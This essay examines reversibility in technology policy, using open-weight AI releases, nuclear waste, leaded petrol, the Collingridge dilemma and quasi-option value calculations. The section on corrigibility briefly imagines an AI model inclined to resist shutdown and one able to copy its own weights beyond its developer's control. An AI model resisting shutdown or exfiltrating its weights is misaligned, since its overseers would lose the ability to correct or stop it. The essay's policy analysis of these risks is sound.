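# Reversibility in Transformative Technology and the Option to Slow Down

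## What it means to be able to reverse course

In the study of technology, reversibility is the degree to which people can undo a step they have taken. It becomes a concern whenever a powerful technology spreads before anyone fully knows its effects, as nuclear energy did after the Second World War and as artificial intelligence (AI) is doing now.

Whether a company can reverse the release of an AI system depends on how it released it. If the company runs the system on its own computers and customers use it over the internet, it can switch the system off, keep everything needed to run it, and switch it back on if the worry proves unfounded. In August 2025, OpenAI instead released two systems for anyone to download. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could retrain the systems to bypass their safety refusals, and that it would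 have no way to add protections or revoke access after release. OpenAI could delete the files from its own site, but everyone who had already downloaded them would still have them.

Those people hold the model's weights. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. In a training run, computers feed the model huge amounts of text or other data and adjust the weights little by little until the output improves. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres for weeks or months. The finished weights are a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware and train it further at a small fraction of the original cost, which is how an attacker would strip out the refusals. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether the developer sells access to it, publishes the weights (an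 "open-weight" release) or uses it inside the company. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

There is little dispute that releasing a model's weights openly cannot be reversed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on policy for open-weight models, describes them as having "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats their misuse as a problem that countries share, because the risks cross borders and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

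### A matter of degree

Sorting steps into reversible and irreversible ones is not very useful, because the result depends on how strictly the terms are defined. In the strictest sense, everything is irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis for an afternoon when he could have worked, and who can never get that time back. But most changes would count as reversible if it were enough that they could be undone with sufficient money and centuries of time.

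Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. He defines it as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system", on a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility at the far end. Where a step falls on the scale depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and whether anything can substitute for what it destroyed. Applying this to a technology raises four questions: what state would a reversal restore, who could restore it, at what cost, and how quickly?

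We need to specify which state a reversal restores, because it can restore a function without restoring the specific system that performed it. If a company replaces a faulty model with last month's version, it restores the service. That will satisfy most customers, but it may not satisfy one who built a product around the quirks of the withdrawn version.

Whether a step is reversible depends on who would have to reverse it. Specialists in radioactive waste have studied this question closely. Most countries with nuclear power plan to bury their most dangerous waste deep underground, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012) describes such burial as always reversible in principle, even after the containers have decayed. But digging up the waste would be a major engineering job, and the programmes that plan for it assume a future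 society able and willing to do it. A village above the repository with no mining equipment could not remove the waste itself.

Besides costing money, retrieving waste late in a repository's life would expose workers to radiation and might require new facilities to hold the waste. Retrieval also becomes harder and more expensive as the builders seal more galleries. This is a small example of what Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control, in which a technology is easy to change at first but has become hard to change by the time its effects are known.

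Researchers use "reversible" most loosely when it comes to how quickly a change must be undone. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of the terms and found that about three quarters never defined them. Some authors used "irreversible" for an absolute end, such as extinction. Others meant "too slow to matter to us", and the standard for that varies. In its fifth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change counted a change as irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change itself had taken. Its sixth assessment compares recovery with whatever timescale is of interest. If an ice sheet shrank over a thousand years and would need another thousand to grow back, the loss is reversible by the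 older test but irreversible by the newer one for anybody planning a century ahead. With software, the relevant timescale is usually how fast harm spreads, so a recall that takes a week does little about a file that circulates in an hour.

The four questions give quite different profiles for the cases so far.

| | Hosted model, switched off | Open-weight model, withdrawn from the developer's site | Nuclear waste in a sealed repository |
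|---|---|---|---|
| What state returns? | Nobody outside the company can use the model; whatever it already produced stays in the world | No new downloads from that site; existing copies go on working | Waste back above ground, in need of a new home |
| Who can do it? | The company alone, if nobody has stolen the weights | Nobody, for the copies already made | A future society with the skill and the will |
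| At what cost? | Lost revenue and disruption to customers | Almost nothing to delist; no known price buys back every copy | A major engineering project, with radiation risk to workers |
| How quickly? | As fast as the company can act | Never, for the copies already made | Slowly, after fresh authorisation |

Whether a step can be reversed does not settle whether it is bad. Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible", and considers for each whether the word is used only to describe or also to judge. Buhr and colleagues observe that environmental research often uses it to do both, and it is easy to do the same when writing about AI. Teaching a population to read is beneficial even though it is close to irreversible, and a reversible harm can still be dreadful while it lasts.

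### Harm, use and policy

Someone who calls a technology irreversible may mean that its harm cannot be undone, that people cannot stop using it, or that a government cannot change the policy it adopted in response. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Shutting down a reactor ends its use at once but doesn't repair cells that its radiation has already damaged. In other cases, the harm can be repaired but the technology is hard to stop using. Suppose a bank hands its loan decisions to software. Staff can correct any single wrongful refusal within a day, so the individual harms are mostly reparable. But if the bank has since dismissed its loan officers and rebuilt its procedures around the software, it can't easily go back to making decisions without it.

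Policies can also become hard to reverse. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. The American plan for nuclear waste is an example of entrenchment. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, traces it from 1957, when an expert committee recommended deep burial, to 1982, when Congress wrote burial into law, and 1987, when Congress narrowed the search to one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The government gave up on Yucca Mountain in 2011, but burial remained the preferred solution, even though the country had never opened a repository for civil high-level waste. Bergen argues that the commitment of agencies, the research already done and a settled belief in containment were enough to keep the policy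 in place. He concedes that this can't be proven, because officials never had a realistic alternative to accept or refuse. Still, the case suggests that entrenchment shouldn't be measured only by how widely people use a technology.

### Stopping, undoing and keeping the option

According to Bergen, a technology is fully reversible only if people can both stop its further development and deployment and undo the unwanted outcomes it has already had. OpenAI can decline to publish the weights of its next model, but that would not retrieve copies of the weights it has already published. Similarly, a general slowdown in AI development would leave existing models in place, so it could help only by affecting steps that developers had not yet taken.

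The Nuclear Energy Agency distinguishes reversibility, the ability to go back on a decision, from reversal, the act of doing so. Reversibility requires provisions made beforehand. For a nuclear waste repository, these might include more durable containers, backfill that is easier to dig out, or a longer wait before sealing the galleries. The agency also recommends fixed points at which officials decide whether to carry on, using criteria agreed in advance, because an improvised reversal can look arbitrary and breed mistrust. The aim is to make going back possible with reasonable effort, though it may still be difficult.

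An option can be worth having even if it is never used. Sunstein compares such precautions to a purchase. A regulator who is unsure how bad a loss will be spends something now to stay flexible, and if the danger turns out to be small, the option expires unused. So a person can consistently want the means to slow AI development and oppose slowing it today, a position that some AI companies, employees and legislators took in 2026.

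Keeping an option open can make it harder to change course, though. Bergen argues that making buried waste retrievable for a time answered some of the objections to burial, and so reduced the pressure to develop alternatives. The programme became harder to leave, even though officials could reverse many small decisions within it. Something similar could happen with AI if a company's ability to withdraw any one model reassured people who would otherwise question their growing dependence on such models.

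### What reversibility is not

Resilience is the capacity to keep functioning after being harmed. A hospital that switches to paper records during a cyberattack is resilient, but it can't undo the theft of the patient files that the attackers copied. Resilience and reversibility do support each other, because a society with money and working institutions to spare can survive reversals that would ruin a weaker one.

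The precautionary principle is a rule about when to act. In the version that governments agreed at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The rule therefore also covers damage that is serious but reversible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, records the usual complaints that the principle has many interpretations, that governments apply it inconsistently, and that it can stifle innovation. Someone who accepts all these complaints about the rule can still want to know, before taking a step, whether that step can be reversed.

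Corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction, is a property of its behaviour, while reversibility depends on the people and institutions around it. A perfectly obedient model cannot be recalled once a million people have downloaded it, whereas a model inclined to resist shutdown may still be easy to switch off if it runs only on one company's machines and lacks the skill to prevent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists testing a system's ability and tendency to undermine control separately from the problem of open weights. A system capable of copying its own weights elsewhere would combine the two problems, because the company's off switch would no longer be enough to stop it.

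### Three hard cases

Publishing a method looks like the clearest example of an irreversible step, because no one can make the world forget it. But people may still be able to prevent its use if it requires rare materials or expensive equipment, and a model's weights likewise need hardware to run on. The effect of a release also depends on what was already public. Before releasing open models in 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one for harm, as an attacker might, and compared it with open models already available. On most of the biological tests, at least one of those existing models came close to matching it without any such retraining. If that comparison was sound, the release was irreversible but added little to the biological risk that already existed. A long series of releases can still add up to a large increase in capability, even if each is only slightly ahead of the one before.

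Compensation counts as reversal only where money can replace what a person lost, and how far it can is partly for that person to judge. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if what can be done is not enough, and he adds that outsiders may be unable to tell. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-assisted fraud and AI-made sexual images of real people are both well documented. A fraud victim who gets her money back is more or less where she started, but sexual images of a woman will go on circulating however much a court awards her.

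The last case is a reversal that the law allows but nobody can carry out. A court might order the deletion of every copy of a model, and the developer might comply, while thousands of copies remain on private machines in countries where the court has no authority. The release is legally reversible, but under the second of the four questions, who could restore the earlier state, it is irreversible until somebody gains the power to find and remove those copies. For nuclear waste, Bergen similarly asks whether an authorised body would be "reasonably able" to switch to another solution. An AI regulator that had the legal right to halt a training run, but no way of knowing where one was under way, would also fail this test.

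## Why a technology is easiest to change when least is known about it

Buried nuclear waste becomes harder to retrieve over time, which is a small example of the dilemma of control. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, meant the dilemma to apply to technology in general.

Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. In his view, people learn about those effects mainly by using the technology widely, and wide use also makes it hard to change. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his book: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

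The argument depends on the idea that using a technology both reveals its effects and makes it harder to change. If laboratory tests could reveal everything about a technology, its makers could fix it before anybody relied on it. Collingridge thought there was no hope of discovering social effects that early, so he asked instead why mature technologies are so hard to change.

### Four causes of inflexibility

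He studied four causes: entrenchment, competition, long lead times and large scale.

Entrenchment happens when other technologies and habits adjust to a technology. When most people in a town own cars, builders put up houses that residents can reach only by car, and shops move to the edge of town, where parking is easy. Getting rid of cars would then mean moving the houses and shops too, even though nobody decided that the town must have cars forever. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) compares a technology in this state to a train on a track.

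Competition discourages companies from changing alone, because a company that abandons a profitable process loses sales to rivals that keep it. Countries face the same problem. Genus and Stirling describe how competition can also leave society with fewer options. Once rivals share a picture of the future, they compete to reach that future first and stop exploring alternatives.

Long lead times delay the discovery of mistakes. Suppose a utility orders one power station a year, each station takes eight years to build, and a fault in the design shows up after two years of running. The utility will have ordered ten stations before it learns of the fault. If each station took only one year to build, the utility would have ordered three.

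Large scale makes each mistake bigger. A utility with a hundred small generators can replace a few at a time and try different designs, whereas one with a single huge plant must accept its faults or lose the whole supply. Collingridge looked for large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure in system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. These features can make output cheap if all goes well, but they make errors slow and expensive to correct.

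In a chapter on what he called the hedging circle, Collingridge showed how mistakes in planning energy supply can go unnoticed. Planners fear shortages, so they assume that demand will grow quickly and build large power stations to meet it. Once the stations open, consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity. Demand then rises as forecast, so the forecast looks correct. Because planners count only the cost of failing to meet demand, building more large stations seems safer to them than investing in small generators or energy efficiency.

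### Lead in petrol

Lead in petrol is a longer example of entrenchment, and Collingridge knew it well. He supervised McEvoy's doctoral thesis on it, *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (1979), and later co-wrote an article on expert advice about lead.

Engines "knock" when fuel ignites at the wrong moment, which wastes power and can damage the engine. Researchers at General Motors first tried lead as a cure in 1921. They had other additives to choose from but believed lead would make more money, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. One alternative was ethanol, though Kovarik reports in *ETHYL* that a gallon of petrol needed about a pint and a half of it to match three grams of the lead compound. Switching to another additive would have been fairly easy then, because few engines or refineries yet depended on lead.

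After workers died making the additive for leaded petrol, scientists urged the American government to investigate the danger to the public, according to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* includes a 1925 warning from Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed.

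But nobody could prove that small doses of lead harmed people. Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead, had studied industrial workers and concluded that it was harmful only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. McEvoy reports that city dwellers in Britain typically had 10 to 25. Kehoe also found up to 15 in rural Mexicans who lived far from any industry, and inferred that such levels were natural and safe. Patterson, another scientist, replied that the natural level should be as low as 0.2, which would put British city dwellers at 50 to 125 times that level. Kehoe's threshold turned out to be wrong, and Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge used him as an example of how a few experts can dominate a field.

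By 1968, the United States was putting about 260,000 tons of lead a year into petrol, roughly a fifth of all the lead it consumed. Refineries and engines had developed together around the additive. Without it, refiners would have to process crude oil differently to make petrol of the same quality, or carmakers would have to build engines that could run on poorer fuel.

In 1979, McEvoy still considered the evidence of harm inconclusive, and in most cases barely circumstantial. But he warned that if governments waited for proof, the damage to children's development might be irreversible. He could estimate the cost of removing the lead but not the benefit. So he compared methods by their cost per microgram of reduction in blood lead, and suggested that a government might choose a cheap one as insurance.

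Herbert Needleman began publishing stronger evidence that year. He had measured the lead in thousands of children's milk teeth and found that the more exposed children scored, on average, four points lower on IQ tests. The lead industry responded by asking Congress to abandon or delay its planned legislation, according to Sutton's history of the campaign against leaded petrol.

Catalytic converters helped to displace leaded petrol. They use platinum to clean a car's exhaust, and lead stops the platinum from working, as Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* explains. Once carmakers fitted converters as standard, new cars needed unleaded petrol, which gave refiners a reason to remove the lead.

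The story supports Collingridge's claim that a technology becomes harder to change over time, but it fits less well with his claim that its harms are hard to foresee early on. Scientists foresaw the harm in the 1920s, when changing course was still easy, but they couldn't supply the proof that the authorities wanted. How much we need to know before controlling a technology depends on how much harm we are willing to risk while we wait to learn more. The dilemma is therefore milder for a government that will act on a well-founded suspicion.

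### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, so he didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. He concluded that we should choose technologies whose errors we can find quickly and fix cheaply.

First, he wanted decisions to be easy to correct, or "corrigible". Somebody has to keep looking for mistakes for as long as the technology is in use, and critics with no stake in it need access to the evidence. This costs money, and companies may be reluctant to invest in a technology that the authorities keep reconsidering.

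He also wanted systems to be easy to control, so that a remedy would be cheap and quick to apply. When nobody knows in advance what a remedy would cost, he recommended choosing options with low fixed costs. Suppose one plant costs £900 million to build and £10 million a year to run, while another costs £100 million to build and £60 million a year to run. Over twenty years, the second costs £1,300 million, which is £200 million more than the first. But if the government has to close the plant after three years, the second will have cost £280 million, which is £650 million less than the first.

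Ignoring interest, this is a good bargain if the chance of early closure is above about 24 per cent. Collingridge distrusted such calculations because someone ignorant of a technology's effects has no sound basis for estimating the probability. Economists and decision theorists do calculate the gain from being able to use later information, which they call quasi-option value.

Maintaining several alternatives is another way to avoid depending on any one technology. A country can support gas, wind and nuclear power at once, but each industry will then be smaller, and its output may cost more. Some of the alternatives will never repay the investment.

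Finally, Collingridge preferred choices that would do little damage if they proved wrong. A city that is unsure how many people will use a new route can run buses before it builds a tram line. If it has overestimated demand, it can move the buses elsewhere within weeks. If demand is as high as it hoped, passengers will get a slower service than a tram would have given them.

Collingridge's general rule was to avoid decisions that we can't take in small steps. Liebert and Schmidt object that taking his criteria seriously might stop people from developing new technologies altogether. Genus and Stirling acknowledge that climate change is also a problem for him, because it seems to require fast, large-scale changes. If a government replaced its coal plants only as quickly as it could correct every mistake, the delay might do more damage than the caution prevented.

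### Path dependence

Economists have their own explanation for why technologies become hard to replace, called path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including accidental ones. W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that path dependence can occur when a technology has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Pearson (2016) lists the four sources of increasing returns that Arthur identified. Producers spread their fixed costs over more units, they get better at making the product, buyers become more confident that it will last, and users benefit from having the same technology as others.

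In a simple example, two incompatible technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Half the buyers value A at 10 and B at 7, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 7. Each technology becomes worth 1 more for every person who has already bought it. At first, everyone buys the one they prefer. But once A has four more users than B, even people who prefer B do better with A, because 7 plus the lead of 4 is more than 10, so everyone buys A from then on. If each buyer is equally likely to be of either kind, one technology will gain a four-user lead after sixteen purchases on average, and nobody can know beforehand which it will be.

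The worse technology can also win by luck. Suppose that each earlier purchase of B adds 2 to its value instead of 1, while each purchase of A still adds only 1. There is a one in sixteen chance that the first four buyers all prefer A. If they do, a fifth buyer who prefers B will still choose A, because A is now worth 11 to her and B only 10, and every later buyer will choose A too. A will be worth less than 110 to the hundredth buyer, whereas B would have been worth more than 200 to her if the previous 99 had all chosen it.

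In 1985, the economic historian Paul David proposed the QWERTY keyboard as a real case of a technology becoming hard to replace. Typewriter makers adopted the layout in the 1870s, partly to keep the type bars from jamming. Typists learned it, employers bought machines that typists could use, and QWERTY stayed in use long after jamming stopped being a problem. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy tests in which typists who switched to it soon gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining.

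Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that these tests were badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in them. A later government test, in 1956, found that retraining typists wasn't worthwhile. Liebowitz and Margolis argued more generally that lasting, inefficient lock-in should be rare, because the owner of a much better technology can make money by helping people switch, for instance by lending them machines or paying for their training.

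This works best when one company can organise the whole switch. In *Escaping Lock-in*, a study of electric vehicles, Cowan and Hulten (1996) point out that lock-in can also arise between industries. A company with a better car still needs other businesses to provide charging points and repair shops. In their review, *Unlocking lock-in and path dependency*, Goldstein et al. (2022) raise the question of whether lock-in is always bad. It isn't, because having one keyboard layout everywhere is convenient even if a slightly better one exists.

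Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguished outcomes that people regret with hindsight from those they could have avoided with what they knew at the time. They counted only the avoidable ones as market failures. But Collingridge was mostly worried about choices that seem reasonable when we make them and turn out badly later, so his dilemma remains even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about keyboards. Companies also have little profit motive to replace a technology when its harm falls on other people, as it did with leaded petrol.

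### How well the dilemma holds up

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that regulators have done better than the dilemma suggests. One reason is that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. We can predict what a new engine's exhaust will do without understanding everything about the engine, because the chemistry of air pollution is the same whatever the source. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before cleaning them up, but the argument for regulation became easier to win as traffic grew and engineers developed better controls. In other cases, such as nuclear power and aviation, the article credits precautions that operators built into their equipment and routines.

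Regulators have had more trouble when scientists discovered a new kind of harm from something already in wide use. Los Angeles was full of cars by the time researchers worked out, in the 1950s, how exhaust fumes formed smog. The article concludes that an unfamiliar mechanism of harm is a better sign that regulation will be difficult than an unfamiliar technology is. It adds that letting regulation catch up later succeeds only if the environment doesn't suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage first.

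Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge never says exactly what "early" and "late" mean in his dilemma. There could be a period in between when people know enough to act and the technology is still easy enough to change. Whether there is one depends on how quickly knowledge grows compared with how quickly the technology becomes hard to change, so careful monitoring should lengthen it and rapid adoption should shorten it. They also criticise the assumption that control has to come from politicians outside the research. Researchers help to shape a technology as they develop it, and we can question their purposes at the start, even if we can't yet predict the consequences.

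### The dilemma and AI

Recent work on AI mostly uses the dilemma to explain why laws lag behind. *The Moral Check* (2026) and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connect it with the "pacing problem", legal institutions' difficulty keeping up with technological change. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on a book about global AI governance, uses it to help address the question of when to act. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because companies continuously deploy systems in critical infrastructure, where people may recognise the harm only after it has become serious.

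*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) applies the dilemma to the possibility of AI systems becoming conscious, and argues that governments should prepare before anyone has proof. Better studies eventually settled the matter in the case of lead, but we might never learn whether AI is conscious by using it more widely. A government that waited for proof could therefore never prepare.

Others look for ways to regulate without resolving the uncertainty first. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticises the European Union's AI Act for presuming that lawmakers can define and contain risks in advance, and proposes rules that account for probabilities. Demos Helsinki, a think tank, recommends that regulators and developers start working together early and keep testing and revising what they do. This is close to what Collingridge wanted, and it has a similar drawback, since companies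 would have to plan around rules that might change.

It is also unclear what a regulator of AI would control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* includes AI among the technologies that are hard to govern because one name covers many activities with very different risks. A rule for "AI" in general could burden a harmless spell checker and still miss a dangerous system that the regulator hadn't thought of.

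Collingridge's four causes apply unevenly to AI. Competition between companies and between countries is intense, and the data centres that train frontier models are large and expensive. But a company that hosts its own model can correct a fault much faster than a utility can rebuild a power station. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the easiest time to act is before publication, when the developer has only its own tests to go on.

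## What it is worth to keep a choice open

A developer that is unsure whether to publish a model's weights can gather more evidence first, but nobody gets the benefits of publication in the meantime. To judge whether waiting is worthwhile, the developer needs some idea of what the evidence would be worth. Economists studying land use worked out how to estimate this in the 1970s.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness. They found that if a step is irreversible and better information will arrive later, comparing today's average costs and benefits undervalues waiting. Claude Henry reached the same result independently that year and called the resulting tendency to hold back the "irreversibility effect."

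The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the value of keeping a choice open with a forest that a government could preserve or clear for farming. The government knows what the crops would earn, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Suppose that waiting and then preserving the forest is worth 320 if the information is valuable and 60 if it isn't, while waiting and then clearing the forest is worth 140 either way. A government that waits until it knows can preserve the forest if the information is valuable and clear it otherwise. Conventional analysis would value preservation at an average of 320 and 60, as though the government had to keep the forest even after learning that the information wasn't valuable.

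### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a new technology. Suppose it has a 0.8 probability of being benign and a 0.2 probability of being harmful. In each of two periods, deploying it yields 10 if it is benign and minus 30 if it is harmful. Researchers will learn which it is before the second period, whether or not anyone has deployed it by then. For simplicity, a gain counts the same in either period.

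| | Total if benign | Total if harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy now, irrevocably | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Wait, then deploy without knowing the truth | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Wait, then deploy only if benign | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Deploy now, withdraw if harmful | 20 | −30 | 10 |

One period of deployment is worth 2 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), so two periods are worth 4. A planner who could only deploy now or never would therefore deploy. But if she can wait one period and deploy only if the technology proves benign, she gets 8 on average (0.8 × 10). Waiting is worth twice as much as irrevocable deployment, even though it gives up a period of benefits.

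If she can withdraw the technology at will, deploying now is better still. She gets an average of 2 in the first period and 8 in the second, for a total of 10. Withdrawal only stops further use, so a harmful technology still causes a loss of 30 in the first period.

### Quasi-option value

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, defined quasi-option value as the value of waiting when the decision maker will learn more before choosing again, minus the value of waiting when she won't. In the example, waiting is worth 8 with learning. Without learning, she would face the same odds in the second period as in the first, so she would deploy and get 2 on average. The quasi-option value is therefore 6.

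Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, write this in symbols. Let θ be the unknown truth, B₁ and B₂ the benefits in the two periods, and let 1 mean that the planner has deployed and 0 that she hasn't. E means the average over the possible truths, weighted by their probabilities, and max means the larger of two quantities. The value of waiting is then:

- with learning, V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]
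- without learning, V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Quasi-option value is V̂(0) − V*(0), and the two terms differ only in the order of operations. For V̂(0), the planner will learn the truth, so she picks the better action for each possible truth and then averages the resulting values. For V*(0), she won't learn it, so she has to average each action's value first and then pick one action for every case. V̂(0) is never lower than V*(0), because a planner who learns the truth can always ignore it.

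The value of keeping a choice open does not depend on risk aversion. The calculation uses only averages, so even a planner who is indifferent between a certain 4 and a gamble worth 4 on average will prefer 8 to 4. Environmental economists also use "option value" to mean the difference between what people would pay in advance for an uncertain benefit and its average value to them. According to the OECD, that difference arises when people are risk-averse, whereas quasi-option value arises whether or not they are.

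Quasi-option value is easily confused with the net advantage of waiting, which in the example is 8 minus 4, or 4. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found that the economist Freeman had confused the two and so wrongly concluded that quasi-option value could be negative. Only the net advantage of waiting can be negative. If the probability that the technology is benign were 0.95, waiting would be worth 9.5 and irrevocable deployment 16. Quasi-option value would still be positive, at 1.5, but deploying at once would be better. Arrow and Fisher had already pointed out that an irreversible action may be worth taking.

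With these payoffs, a planner who compares averages will deploy irrevocably if she thinks the technology is more than 75 per cent likely to be benign. If she counts the option of waiting, she should deploy only if that chance is above about 86 per cent. Between the two figures, ignoring later information leads her to deploy too soon. Below 75 per cent, it could lead her to permanently give up a technology that might soon prove safe.

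Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a kind of tax that would correct the error of a planner who ignores future learning. She thinks that waiting is worth 2 and deploying 4. A charge of 6 on irrevocable deployment would reduce its value to minus 2, so she would wait. A planner who accounts for learning already values waiting at 8 and deploying at 4, so she doesn't need the charge. If she added the 6 to her 8, she would count the benefit of learning twice.

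### How large it can be

Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper estimates quasi-option value for a mountain habitat in Mexico where botanists had found a perennial wild relative of corn. Plant breeders might use the plant to make corn cheaper to grow, but only if the habitat survived. The paper's partly hypothetical figures assume a 25 per cent chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would. On average, future development was worth $3.11 billion and future preservation $0.76 billion.

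The quasi-option value was still $328 million, so developing the land at once was justified only if the immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the chance of learning more would have developed the land for any immediate gain.

Empirical estimates are scarce and vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified preserving more land, but quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation respondents implicitly wanted for committing now, instead of waiting a year to learn more, was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey measured how much people seemed to value the chance to learn, which may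 differ from how much they would gain from it.

### Why easier reversal can justify going sooner

Irrevocable and fully reversible deployment are extremes, and most technologies fall somewhere between them. Suppose that the planner deploys now, and that there is a probability h that she will be unable to withdraw the technology in the second period. If she is stuck with it, the second period is worth 2 on average, and if she isn't, it is worth 8. The total value of deploying now is

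2 + 8(1 − h) + 2h = 10 − 6h.

Waiting is worth 8, so she should deploy now if h is below one third and wait if it is above. Deploying now is worth 9.4 if h is 0.1 and 7 if h is 0.5.

Nobody will want to withdraw a benign technology, so h matters only if the technology turns out to be harmful. It also has to describe the situation when the harm is discovered. A planner who ignored entrenchment and judged h by conditions at launch would deploy too readily.

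The same calculation can include the cost and speed of withdrawal. If withdrawal is certain to work but costs c, the planner has a 0.2 chance of having to pay it, so deployment is worth 10 − 0.2c. This is more than the 8 from waiting if c is below 10, which is what a benign technology yields in one period. If withdrawal is free but slow, and a harmful technology keeps doing damage for a third of the second period, deploying now is worth as much as waiting.

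A developer that makes a technology easier to withdraw can therefore have good reason to deploy it sooner. Suppose h is 0.5, and for a cost of 1 the developer can build safeguards that reduce it to 0.1. Deployment is then worth 8.4 after subtracting that cost, so it goes from being worse than waiting to being better. Similarly, a company that was unsure about an AI model could reasonably host it now and publish the weights later, if at all.

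*The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* considers the limiting case, in which investors can fully reverse an investment. They then need only compare its current revenue with the current cost of the capital, and uncertainty about the future does not affect the timing. But the first period still has to be worthwhile in itself, and it may not be if the damage before stopping is severe. If the harmful outcome were minus 50 instead of minus 30, one period of deployment would be worth minus 2 on average. Even fully reversible deployment would then be worth only 6, and the planner should wait.

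### Real options in investment

Businesses face a similar choice when they decide whether to build a factory. In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at an agreed price. A company that could build a factory this year or next holds something like an option, which it uses up when it builds. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued that such a company should count the lost option as part of the cost of the investment. This approach is called real options because it deals with physical projects instead of financial contracts.

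*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that the usual rule, to invest whenever the expected benefits exceed the costs, doesn't properly account for the value of waiting. In its simulations, that value could be significant.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives an example that also allows for impatience. A project costs 1 and will return either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Investing now is worth 1 on average. An investor who waits until she knows the return will invest only in the good case, which gives her an even chance of gaining 3 a period later. Waiting is better if she values a gain next period at more than two thirds of the same gain today. If the interest rate is high enough, or the wait for the answer long enough, she should invest at once.

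Real options and quasi-option value are closely related. Fisher (1997) compared them in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, and Traeger later worked out the exact difference. Dixit and Pindyck measure how much more the whole opportunity is worth when the investor can postpone and learn than when the choice is now or never. In the technology example, that is 8 minus 4, or 4. Quasi-option value is 6 because it compares waiting with learning to waiting without learning.

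Both measures lead to the same decision if the planner applies them properly. Traeger's rule adds the quasi-option value, which is 6, to what he calls the simple option value, which is what she gains from being able to deploy later even if she learns nothing. Here the simple option value is 2. She should wait if the sum exceeds the value of deploying now, and 8 is more than 4. Under Dixit and Pindyck's approach, she should wait because their option value is above zero. The OECD uses "quasi-option value" for a quantity that would be 4 in this example, so two analysts can report different figures only because they define the term differently.

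A company's calculation can also differ from society's. If a rival would take the whole market while the company waited, waiting might be worth nothing to the company, even though it was worth 8 to society. If the harm fell on other people, the company might leave the minus 30 out of its calculation.

### When learning does not favour flexibility

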